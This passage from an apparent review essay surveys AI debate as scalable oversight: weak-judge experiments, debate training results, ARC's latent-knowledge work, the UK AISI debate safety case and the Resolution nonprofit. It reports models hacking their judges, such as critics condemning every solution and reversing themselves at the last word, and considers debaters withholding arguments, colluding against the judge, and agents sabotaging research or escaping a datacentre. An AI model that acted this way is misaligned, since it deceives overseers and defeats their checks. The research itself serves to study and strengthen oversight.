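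Engels and colleagues used these trends to estimate the chance of successful oversight when the overseer is 400 points behind in general ability. They allowed for oversight in stages, where each model supervises a slightly stronger one and every stage has to succeed. The estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for hidden code and 9.4% for a simulated escape attempt. All four estimates were lower for stronger systems. Part of debate's lead may come from the format, since a judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time. The debate estimate also assumes that the debaters oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

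### Five pairs of models

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when debate helps a judge that can see everything. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution. Another copy, the critic, decided whether it agreed with the solution. Both then gave their reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy condition, only the proposer spoke, always defending its own solution.

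The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right solutions and identifying wrong ones. They also read samples of the transcripts to see how often judges that reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

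| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge did its own checking: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

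The last two differences weren't statistically significant. The gain for Qwen3.5-122B depended partly on instructions that told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence. With simpler instructions, consultancy improved and the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points.

Debate helped only when the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could from the solution alone, and the judge checked the critic's claims. With gpt-oss, the critic was slightly worse than the judge at telling right from wrong, and with the smaller Qwen models it was only 0.7 points better. Judges that didn't benefit tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of checking them.

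*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a case in which a critic helped the judge catch a faulty program. The task was to build a tree with *n* points whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The proposer's program reported that no such tree existed only when *s* was less than *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and approved the program. When a critic was added, it suggested testing *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, which is impossible because the total must be at least 5. The judge worked through this case and rejected the program.

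In the other example, a gpt-oss critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when *n* = 0. The judge wrote a table of checks in which the program handled zero as a special case, although the code contained no such case, and confidently approved the program. The critic had narrowed the dispute to one small check, as the theorem requires, but the judge got that check wrong.

Elasky and colleagues also tested the first condition by changing the judge. When Qwen3.5-122B judged debates between copies of itself, debate's gain over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the new judge did much better without a critic while the score for debate hardly changed. The second condition has weaker support because both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show whether a careless judge would waste the advice of a much better critic.

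A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?* objected that macro-F1 can reward a change in how often a judge approves solutions, even if the judge gets no better at telling right from wrong. If half of the solutions are right, a judge that approves at random half of the time scores 50, while one that approves at random 90% of the time scores about 40. This effect can't explain the main result. A judge that had only become stricter would have approved fewer right and wrong solutions, but after reading the critic's opening message, the Qwen3.5-35B judge approved 35 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and about 2 points more of the right ones.

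A more serious objection in the discussion was that a critic who may agree with the proposer isn't an adversary, just part of a more elaborate grading system. Elasky and colleagues let the critic choose its side to make the comparison with consultancy fair, since the consultant also defended an answer it had chosen. But in the three pairs where debate helped, judges who saw the critic's message scored within 3 points of the critic's own verdicts. If developers trusted the critic, they could use those verdicts directly. Oversight needs a separate judge mainly because the critic might be dishonest, and this experiment gave the critic no reason to be dishonest.

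### Do more rounds help?

Prediction 3 is that more rounds add power. Experiments without training have mostly found no benefit to the judge.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | One to six rounds | No gain; GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse after two |
| Kenton and colleagues | One or three rounds | No significant difference |
| *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* | Two or four turns | No significant difference |
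| Elasky and colleagues | One critique, with or without later speeches | No significant difference where debate helped |

In the three pairs that benefited from debate, the critic's opening message accounted for the whole gain. Elasky and colleagues found that judges in these pairs gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches 94% to 99% of the time.

This result is consistent with the theorem, under which debates whose length grows with the question can settle every problem in PSPACE, but not every question needs a long debate. The programming problems have the form ∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*), meaning that there is a program *x* that gives the right output for every input *y*. The proposer supplies the program, the critic supplies an input on which it fails, and the judge checks that input. Two statements are enough if the judge can tell what the right output is, because a rebuttal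 can't change what the program does. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* explains its own result in a similar way, suggesting that its problems may have been too simple to need more turns.

The theorem also assumes optimal play, but models never trained on debate may not know how to use a later round. Elasky and colleagues consider both that rebuttals may be useless and that they may help only after debaters are trained.

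A stronger test of prediction 3 would use a task that one critique can't settle, such as counting the primes up to 100 with a judge who can test only single numbers. Suppose the debaters can count primes reliably, and the judge can follow the additions and test the one number left at the end. If the judge still did no better after seven halvings of the range than after one, prediction 3 would have failed in a case where the theory clearly favours more rounds. None of the studies in the table ran such a test.

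Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization* did find a benefit from rebuttals, using a different measure. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model estimated how likely each solution was to be right. The researchers then calculated how often the best-scoring solution in a small random sample would be right. Selecting the best-scoring solution imitates the pressure of training, which also favours whatever the judge approves of, without changing the model.

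On programming problems, solutions chosen by the judge's score alone were more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critique removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped on puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, an earlier version of the ARC test, but lowered accuracy on proofs written in Lean. Using the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no detectable difference. These results come from only 28 questions, because the debaters' text cost about $500 per question.

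The critic's instructions may explain why rebuttals helped here but not in the study by Elasky and colleagues. Arcadia Alignment forbade the critic to concede, so the critic attacked even correct solutions, and the proposer needed a chance to answer false accusations. In the other study, the critic could agree with a correct solution. The effect of extra rounds may also depend on the judge's strength and on whether the debaters are being trained. Extra rounds made GPT-3.5-Turbo a worse judge of untrained debaters, but *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that extra rounds during training helped more when the judge was weaker.

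## Training models by debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but most later experiments used debaters that hadn't been trained to debate. Two of the five predictions can't be tested without such training. Prediction 4 is that self-play finds honest equilibria, and prediction 5 is that debate-trained systems are about as capable as unrestricted ones.

Training a model to win a judge's approval can teach it to exploit the judge's errors. Suppose a judge accepts any wrong solution written in a certain confident tone, and only 2% of wrong solutions initially have that tone. The weakness hardly affects the judge's accuracy at first. But those solutions receive more reward than other wrong ones, so training makes the tone more common, and the judge is wrong more often even though it has not changed. In debate, an opponent is supposed to point out the trick, but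 the opponent is also learning what works on this judge.

### Debaters with an assigned side

The first attempts used questions about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't see. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) describes training Claude 2 to argue for each of two answers. The two sides didn't see each other's arguments, because models in earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents. The judge, another version of Claude 2, learned from the correct answers alongside the debaters. Over 50 training steps, its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. Each figure combines debaters from different stages of training, so the gain came from improvement in the judge. More skilled debaters didn't clearly make the judge more accurate.

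In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael kept the judge fixed while they trained the debaters. They had first retrained the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, because the original agreed with consultants 72% of the time. The debater, Llama 3 8B, then wrote pairs of speeches for the same side, and training favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in that side. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only imitated earlier transcripts. Training consultants in the same way made them more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate.

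The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before training, while the consultants mostly repeated their own quotations. Arnesen and colleagues also tried a second judge, GPT-4o. The debaters' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51, which suggests that the consultants had learned what persuades one particular judge. Training against an opponent may discourage that, even if the judge makes little use of rebuttals.

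Both experiments assigned debaters the wrong answer half the time, so they couldn't show whether debaters who choose their own answers, as in the 2018 game, learn to choose true ones.

### Training against a fixed judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, a Google DeepMind team let the model choose its answer. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model's verdicts serve as the reward. One debater, Alice, solved a competition-style mathematics problem, the other, Bob, criticised her solution, and a judge decided whether her final answer was right. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both debaters. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights the team kept fixed. Working alone, the judge model solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The debaters' model started slightly below that and soon surpassed it.

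The judge voted eight times on each debate. If six votes went to Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. The team used the correct answers to measure the results, but not to train the debaters. For comparison, they trained Alice without Bob, using only the judge's verdicts. They also trained her on the correct answers to get an approximate upper limit.

| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
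|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the baseline and the ceiling, or about 45%. That percentage is sensitive to small errors, and it comes from only three baseline runs, four debate runs and one ceiling run. It would be 37% if the true ceiling were one point higher and 57% if it were one point lower. The team calculated a 99.9% probability that debate has a higher peak than the baseline, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

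The difference after the peak was more important. Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak with Bob, but without him it fell while her reward kept rising. Developers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when accuracy peaks, so they can't just stop training then.

The team measured the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. This correlation fell steadily without a critic but remained stable for much longer with one. In the runs without a critic, Alice learned to win with text that had nothing to do with the mathematics. One such trick appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial, although the judge hadn't changed. In the debate runs, Alice didn't develop these tricks, though she still skipped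 steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

A trick that fools the judge may work on every problem, while a mathematical method helps with only some of them. When the team trained on a fifth of the data, training on correct answers carried over much less well to new problems, but learning to please the judge was affected less.

The evidence conflicts on whether Bob, the critic, needs training. Arcadia Alignment found no detectable benefit from selecting the most damaging critiques, which suggests that an ordinary critic is enough. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, however, training Alice with a critic that didn't learn alongside her worked no better than training her without one. A difference in method may help explain the conflict. Arcadia Alignment chose among ready-made solutions to each question separately, which couldn't produce a trick that works across questions. Alice can learn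 such a trick in training, and a critic that never learns may not adapt to it.

The DeepMind team also tested whether an extra round could make up for a weaker judge. They weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Without Bob, Alice soon learned to fool this judge. Bob's critique slowed the decline in her accuracy, and letting Alice reply to Bob slowed it further. With that reply, her accuracy nearly matched that of debate with the stronger judge and no reply. In preliminary runs with the stronger judge, the team found no advantage in adding a reply, much as in most experiments with untrained debaters. Prediction 3, that more rounds add power, therefore held only with the weaker judge.

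### Word limits and honest equilibria

DeepMind limited the length of Bob's critiques in all its main debate runs, usually to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer, the judge favoured them for their length, and he won on almost every problem. Alice's accuracy then collapsed, according to the team's post about the paper.

Alice learns from the difference in reward between right and wrong solutions. If the judge accepts 80% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones, a right solution gets 0.6 more reward on average. If Bob can persuade the judge to reject everything, right and wrong solutions both get zero reward, so training doesn't favor right ones.

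Irving and colleagues hoped that honesty would win without this kind of adjustment, but the DeepMind team concludes that debate training will probably teach the players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. Better training wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the 2018 theorem assumes a judge who never makes mistakes. If the judge is biased towards long critiques, Bob's best strategy is to write long ones, true or not, and even perfect training would lead him to do so. A word limit removes that strategy, but it may also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error properly. The 2018 game used short statements too, but its theory doesn't specify how short they must be for honesty to win.

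Bob also had no incentive to be honest when Alice was right. He earned whatever reward she didn't, so he could gain only by misleading the judge, whereas in the 2018 game he could have given the same answer as Alice. In most runs, the team instructed Bob to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often conceded. By the end he rarely conceded and behaved just like a critic instructed to attack.

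The DeepMind team accepts this because developers would keep only Alice's first answer after training. Their post compares Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth. Seeking honesty only from Alice is a weaker goal than the one in prediction 4, where both debaters try to be honest at equilibrium. The results give it some support, since training taught Alice to ignore an instruction to give wrong answers, and she reached a similar peak accuracy. The team calls this a relatively mild test, because a model might hold on to a learned goal more firmly than to an instruction.

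Training seemed to reach a stable outcome, though the evidence does not point to one in which both sides are honest. The team paired each version of Alice with slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. If the two had been cycling through strategies, as Irving and colleagues feared they might, each would have kept doing better against slightly older opponents. Instead, Bob stopped clearly improving after about a quarter of training and Alice after about 40%.

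Another experiment suggests that Bob's knowledge wasn't the main obstacle. The team froze Alice and trained Bob with the correct answers. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well, but made only slow progress when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. Liu and colleagues point out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely, or too inconsistently, for Bob to learn from.

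Guan and Hou tried to train models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in prover-estimator debate, whose theory allows for debaters with limited computing power. They trained the estimator directly on whether each claim was true, but its probabilities didn't reliably improve. The prover barely changed during training, and often split a claim into parts that had little to do with it. They see a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn from them, but their evidence for this is weak because the models were too small to play the game competently. The experiments do show that a proof about equilibrium doesn't help a model that can't produce a sensible argument.

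### Better answers from a worse judge

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) got a different mix of results from a similar game in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. A proposer solved problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition questions, and a critic attacked the solutions. In a longer version, the proposer could reply before the critic's final statement. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B played both debaters, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B was the judge.

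Debate training made proposers more accurate. Their final accuracy was between that of proposers trained on the judge's verdicts without a critic and that of proposers trained on the correct answers. But in the longer version, the judge's verdicts became much less reliable after the first 50 steps, mostly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. Sometimes it agreed with the proposer at first, then reversed itself in its last statement, when the proposer could no longer respond.

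The proposer could still learn because the training algorithm compared eight attempts at the same problem and favoured those that scored above the group's average. Suppose four attempts are right and four are wrong, and the critic has become so persuasive that the judge accepts only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The average acceptance rate is 12.5%, so training still favours right solutions. A critic that makes the judge harsher on all solutions weakens the training signal but doesn't reverse it.

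Several differences in design could explain why the judge held up better in DeepMind's experiment:

| | DeepMind | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard for the model at the start | Mostly within the model's reach |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Private reasoning | No limit on length | Up to 768 tokens (almost 600 words) |
| Critique | Usually 50 to 150 words at most | Up to 768 tokens |
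| Debate runs | Four, with varied settings | One random seed |

The DeepMind team emphasises that it used harder problems and more capable models. It argues that Wells and colleagues had to handicap the Qwen model by restricting its reasoning because it could already solve most of the MATH problems. But DeepMind's critic models also dominated until the team limited the length of their critiques, so length is probably an important part of the explanation. The judge's ability matters too. When Wells and colleagues also used Qwen as the judge, it still began to reject correct solutions, but more slowly and less often. Nobody has changed these features one at a time, so their separate effects remain unknown.

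Wells and colleagues blame the rules more than the models. Their critic, like DeepMind's, was rewarded for every rejection and had the last word. They suggest penalising critiques that the proposer can show are spurious, or having both sides give their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether such changes would produce a robust game or only lead critics to subtler tricks. They are also cautious about the gain in accuracy, because they put more work into the instructions for debate than into the baseline's.

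### The cost in capability

Whether prediction 5 holds depends on the alternative to debate. Developers who have the correct answers can train on them directly, and in DeepMind's experiment the model trained by debate scored 2.6 points lower than one trained that way. The loss was much larger in Kirchner and colleagues' prover-verifier game, although the two experiments used different problems. When only a judge's verdicts were available, debate produced a more capable model than the baseline did, and its lead grew once the baseline started to decline.

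Debate took longer to train than the baseline. To keep the two-player game stable, the DeepMind team cut the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, to a quarter of the baseline's. Only about half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems, while the other half trained Bob to write critiques. Learning one role may also interfere with learning the other, as Irving and colleagues had feared, but separate models for Alice and Bob would need twice the memory. The team doesn't know why accuracy levelled off below the ceiling, or whether longer training or a better judge would close the gap.

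### Open-ended tasks, human judges and stronger models

Both studies used mathematics problems with known answers so that the researchers could tell when the judge was wrong. But debate is intended for tasks without known answers, such as open-ended research, where the DeepMind team expects that judges may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a plausible one. They suggest measuring progress on such tasks with a more powerful model that takes no part in training, but that model could make the same mistakes as the judge.

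Math problems that have a final answer may also be an awkward test of the theory. In the 2018 theorem, the judge can settle the whole debate by checking one small step. DeepMind's judge had to decide whether Alice's answer was correct, not whether her reasoning was. If Bob found a bad step, her answer could still be right, and the judge might have to solve the problem to find out.

Neither study used human judges. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people more consistently than it helped weaker models, but their debaters hadn't been trained on human verdicts, so they had no practice against people. The DeepMind team expects people to design the rules and audit the results but not to judge most training debates, because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens.

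The studies also provide little evidence about models far more capable than their judge. DeepMind's debate-trained model peaked at 74.7% accuracy on problems of which the judge, a model with a similar design and training data, could solve 66.7%. Wells and colleagues used a wider gap in ability, but most of their problems were easy for the debaters. They now suspect that developers will use their most capable models as judges, which would keep the gap small. People would then have to check that those judges are reliable, at least on the small claims that people can still assess.

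Misaligned debaters could also cooperate to fool the judge. The DeepMind team plans to start debate training while models are still well-behaved enough not to do this, and to rely on competition between them to keep them from learning it. Neither experiment began with models that already had a reason to cooperate against the judge.

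## The research programmes built on these ideas

The same group at OpenAI developed debate and amplification. By February 2021, the three researchers who wrote the debate paper had all left the company.

### The first team breaks up

Irving was the first to leave OpenAI, moving to DeepMind, and Christiano stayed to manage the alignment team. In December 2020, the same month that Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments, OpenAI announced that Amodei was leaving with a handful of colleagues. *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a forum discussion of the news, names at least ten others who left around then and mentions that Jan Leike had joined to lead alignment. Christiano left at the end of January 2021.

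People gave reasons for the team's breakup other than disappointment with debate, though the dates might suggest that cause. Amodei's group wanted to do more research and less product development. Christiano wanted to work on more theoretical questions, and would probably have left earlier if Irving's departure hadn't left the team without a manager. OpenAI's *Organizational update* made safety part of the executive Mira Murati's new role, and Murati expected to learn about safety by putting models into products. Barnes stayed for a time but told Filan in 2021 that she no longer worked on debate.

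### From debate to latent knowledge

Barnes and Christiano had concluded that debate couldn't bring out knowledge that a model can't defend step by step. Their next idea, imitative generalisation, was meant to fill that gap. Barnes explained it to Filan with an example in which every husky in the training photos is standing on snow, so a network may learn to call any dog on snow a husky.

To prevent this, developers search for the best written instructions for labelling the photos. People who know nothing about dog breeds try each candidate on the training photos, and developers score it by how accurate their labels are and how plausible they find the instructions. "Huskies look like wolves" and "huskies stand on snow" fit the photos equally well, but the first is more plausible. People then use the winning instructions to label new photos, and the model learns from those labels. For harder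 subjects, the instructions might be too long to read, so people would use debate to check individual passages. Barnes didn't think any existing version would work, because the instructions would have to be as easy to optimise as a neural network and still make sense to people.

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021 to work on such problems. ARC's first technical report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, is about translating between an AI system's model of the world and a person's. For example, a system that monitors a dam may have detected that a sensor has failed, yet report that the dam is safe because a person reading the sensor would believe it is.

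*My research methodology* explains Christiano's reasons for working this way. Most ways of preventing serious deception depend on facts about what neural networks learn and how they generalise. Christiano wanted a method that would work however those facts turned out, and he rejected any method for which someone could tell a plausible story of failure. ARC acknowledges that this approach may miss solutions that exploit the structure of realistic models, but values it because it lets researchers consider many ideas quickly.

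By October 2024, ARC had stopped pursuing most of the approaches in its first report. It now looks for heuristic arguments, which estimate how a system behaves without proving it. A researcher at ARC illustrates the idea with the share of numbers up to 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. If 520 of 1,000 tested numbers did, ordinary sampling would put the overall share at 52%. The kind of estimator ARC wants would start at a presumed 50% and adjust only for the numbers tested, which gives 50.000002%. ARC wants to treat AI models this way because a deceptive model's good behaviour on every tested input may reveal little about its behaviour on the rest.

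This work still draws on complexity theory, although it no longer uses a prover and a judge. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no polynomial-time observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights were scrambled like that, inspecting the finished model would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to record structure as training adds it to the model, but its researchers don't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of how to use that structure.

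### Experiments give way to products

Ought finished its experiments on splitting up tasks at the end of 2019 without settling whether the method works. It then built Elicit, which began as a tool for forecasters and became a research assistant.

In 2022 Ought said that it wanted to build AI systems out of small steps that people endorse, and that this required users who cared about good reasoning on real problems. The team also liked building things and got faster feedback from having a product, Elicit. Elicit might, for example, break down the question of whether a study was double-blind until a small model only had to check whether one paragraph mentioned a placebo. About 10,000 people were using it each month. Ought hoped that other developers would copy the approach out of self-interest, whether or not they cared about safety.

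A year later, Ought (2023) sold its intellectual property to Elicit, by then a separate company with $9 million in funding, and transferred most of its staff there. Ought expected to do very little for the next few years. Elicit can show that splitting up a task is useful, but a product for everyday research is a poor test of whether the method works on questions its users couldn't otherwise check.

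Under Leike, OpenAI also moved towards methods it could use on existing models. It worked on book summaries in 2021, then on critics for summaries, critics for code, and finally the reviewer that checks OpenAI's own software. These projects used a critic, as debate does, but left out the long exchange.

In 2023 OpenAI researchers tried weak-to-strong training, which doesn't need a critic. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, including its mistakes. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically performed almost as well as GPT-3.5, and much better than the model that supplied the labels. The hope is that a strong model will learn the intended task without copying its supervisor's errors. Whether it does depends on how networks generalise, which the theory of interactive proofs doesn't cover.

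### A safety case with blank boxes

Irving kept working on debate at DeepMind and then at UK AISI, where he became chief scientist. In 2025 he and three colleagues wrote the debate safety case, which became the basis for the alignment part of the institute's research agenda. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.

Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI agent that does research inside a sealed datacentre. It works for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and sends out something like a research paper. The developers put the paper through several debates, use it only if it passes them all, and reset the datacentre. The main danger in this scenario is that the agent sabotages the research.

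Nobody can directly check whether the agent's answers are true, so the sketch compares them with the results of an imaginary procedure, M. M would explore every possible argument and counterargument and have a simulated human judge decide each branch. Running it would take far too much computation. The safety case must show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that those answers are mostly true.

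| Link in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can play the game at equilibrium | Theorem |
| Debate gives nearly the same answers as M | Theorem |
| Exploring a tree of arguments leads to the truth | Theoretical arguments |
| Training can find the equilibrium in a realistic time | Theorem about a much simpler game |
| Training has settled down | Observations of the training run |
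| Debaters aren't holding back their best arguments | No known method |
| Human judgements contain few systematic errors | Experiments, such as trial debates |
| The model that stands in for human judges is accurate | Tests of whether it is capable of deception |
| Small errors don't change M's result | Left blank |
| The agent stays honest while in use | Continued training by debate |
| A few bad actions can't cause a disaster | Threat modelling and a calculation |

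The theorems therefore cover only part of the argument, and they depend on other steps in it. Prover-estimator debate, the protocol Buhl and colleagues had in mind for their sketch, provides versions of the first two theorems, but only for stable arguments. Stability is one of those other steps, and the sketch gives no evidence for it.

Debate researchers have called the lack of a method for detecting withheld arguments a major gap. A debater might avoid a strong counterargument because it doesn't want people to learn of it, and training can't reinforce an argument the debater never makes. One suggestion is to stop training one debater, Alice, and keep training her opponent, Bob, against her. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back.

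To illustrate the last link, suppose sabotage takes at least 50 bad actions, and the agent takes 10,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%. It then makes about ten mistakes per run, too few for sabotage even if all are deliberate. The calculation fails if the agent can coordinate its mistakes across runs. It also doesn't apply where one mistake could be catastrophic, which Buhl and colleagues expect for the most dangerous systems.

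They conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more broadly, because they tend to justify a finished system at the point of release. In industries such as aviation, engineers use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism only partly fits the debate sketch, which includes training and continues into use. But the sketch works through only one of the three threats it identifies, leaving out malicious code and escape from the datacentre.

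### A call for complexity theorists

UK AISI also set up the Alignment Project to fund outside researchers. One part of it is for complexity theorists, and AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes every existing debate protocol as insufficient in some way. Its open problems include:

- **Finding Bob's estimates.** The institute thinks the exponential-time algorithm in the existence proof is probably unavoidable, and asks for a proof of this, a counterexample or natural assumptions that would allow a faster one.
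- **Fragile steps.** Most real arguments have at least one, such as working out what a vague question means before gathering evidence. The theorems assume that everyone knows which steps are fragile, which is unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.
- **Honesty without correctness.** If debate can't find the right answer to a question, the current theorems allow it to output anything. A weaker guarantee would be that the model gives its real best guess.
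- **Too many acceptable answers.** A model could choose, from many good research plans, the one that helps it cause harm later. Developers might limit its choice by requiring the text to have a particular hash, but the model could reword its preferred plan until the hash matched.

Irving reported that the project had received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. About 100 were very promising, and funding them would have taken another £13 million to £17 million. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round supported 60 projects, and total funding reached £27 million. The money covers many kinds of alignment research, so these figures don't measure interest in debate.

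### Resolution and the cryptographers

In June 2026 Irving and six others announced a nonprofit called Sequent. Two weeks later, Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that they had renamed it Resolution because a friend's startup was already called Sequent. The new name refers to a method for generating proofs in logic and another for simplifying shapes in geometry.

Resolution brings together researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to neural networks. Resolution's founders argue that AI companies mostly fix problems as they appear, without knowing when their methods will stop working. Reed (2026), summarising an interview with Irving, writes that Irving expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. Resolution wants reasons for confidence before that happens. It hopes to prove that training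 methods such as debate converge to safe behaviour under stated assumptions, and then to bring real training closer to those assumptions. It doesn't expect to prove that neural networks are safe. The founders chose to stay outside the AI companies partly because they might find only obstacles, and "it is easier to be loud from the outside".

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* splits the grant into $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The $108 million alone is several times the Alignment Project's total. But scalable oversight is only one of five research areas Resolution lists, and the founders plan to spend heavily on automating research.

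Academic cryptographers also took up AI oversight in 2026, when Chen and colleagues, Guan and colleagues, and Chiesa and colleagues applied hashes, rewinding and digital signatures to it. Goldwasser, one of the inventors of interactive proofs, had already co-written the 2024 paper on models that prove their own answers. UK AISI had asked whether techniques from proofs with several provers could improve debate, and Guan and colleagues used such techniques to replace debate.

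### How far the theory reached the experiments

At least one rule of debate, cross-examination, came directly from complexity theory. Barnes told Filan that the idea of questioning an earlier copy of a debater came from Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism for a complexity class.

Few experiments were designed around a theorem. Those that were include:

| Experiment | What the theory predicted | Result |
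|---|---|---|
| Hammond and Adam-Day | A verifier gains from asking questions, and more from a second prover | The first held, but a second prover didn't help |
| Guan and colleagues | The verifier's queries don't grow with the computation | Held, on a task that didn't need a prover |
| Guan and Hou | Prover-estimator debate rewards honesty at equilibrium | The models were too weak to play properly |

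The work of Kirchner and colleagues is a mixed case, because they derived a reward from their theorem but got better training results with a reward that violated the theorem's conditions.

Most debates with human judges or untrained models used the theory only as motivation. They had two opposing sides, as in the 2018 paper, but left out the repeated narrowing of a dispute that its proof depends on. Buhl and colleagues similarly note that most experiments used stories from QuALITY and simple protocols with little recursion.

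Anthropic in 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2026 described debate training done in research experiments, which isn't evidence that any released model was trained this way. Developers don't publish everything about their training, so one of them may have used debate in a product without saying so. OpenAI's code reviewer is in everyday use, but it is a critic, and no opponent rebuts its comments.

### Was the framing worth it?

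The best argument for the framing is that it exposed a serious problem early and with few resources. Barnes and colleagues found obfuscated arguments by having people debate physics puzzles, before language models could debate. The 2018 proof helped to explain the failure because it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. A team that had only tried debate on models might have blamed the models and waited for better ones.

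Barnes gave Filan another reason for starting with an idealised game. If the truth has no advantage even when two equally skilled debaters argue before a judge, it is hard to see what else would work. Barnes also thought the dismal state of political debate was weak evidence against the idea, since few people have tried to design debates that favour the truth.

Resolution's founders expect theory to become more useful as AI systems do more of the research. Automated researchers can produce many plausible results, and proofs give people a second way to filter them. The founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but they also say their proofs will concern toy versions of the problem, so experiments could always add something.

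The case against the framing is that it led researchers to study players that don't exist. They worked out what debaters with unlimited computing power could achieve, and proved that a good estimator exists without giving a practical way to find one. Meanwhile, some of the choices that mattered most in training, such as a word limit on critiques, came from trial and error.

The team also idealised the judge. Barnes said they had basically assumed that judges would follow their instructions, but a debater might persuade them not to. In American competitive debating, teams sometimes argue that the judge has a moral duty to vote for them. Barnes recalled one team that claimed its victory would make debating more fun, and so benefit students. A rule against such appeals would be awkward, because some questions for an AI system are about what a person ought to do.

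The framing has been better at finding flaws in proposals than at producing training methods. That is still valuable because theory costs much less than training a large model, but it doesn't justify treating a theorem about equilibrium as evidence about a trained system. Resolution's founders accept much of this criticism. They write that debate is "useless" if practical training can't reach its safe equilibria, and four of the seven founders came from Timaeus, which studies how networks learn.
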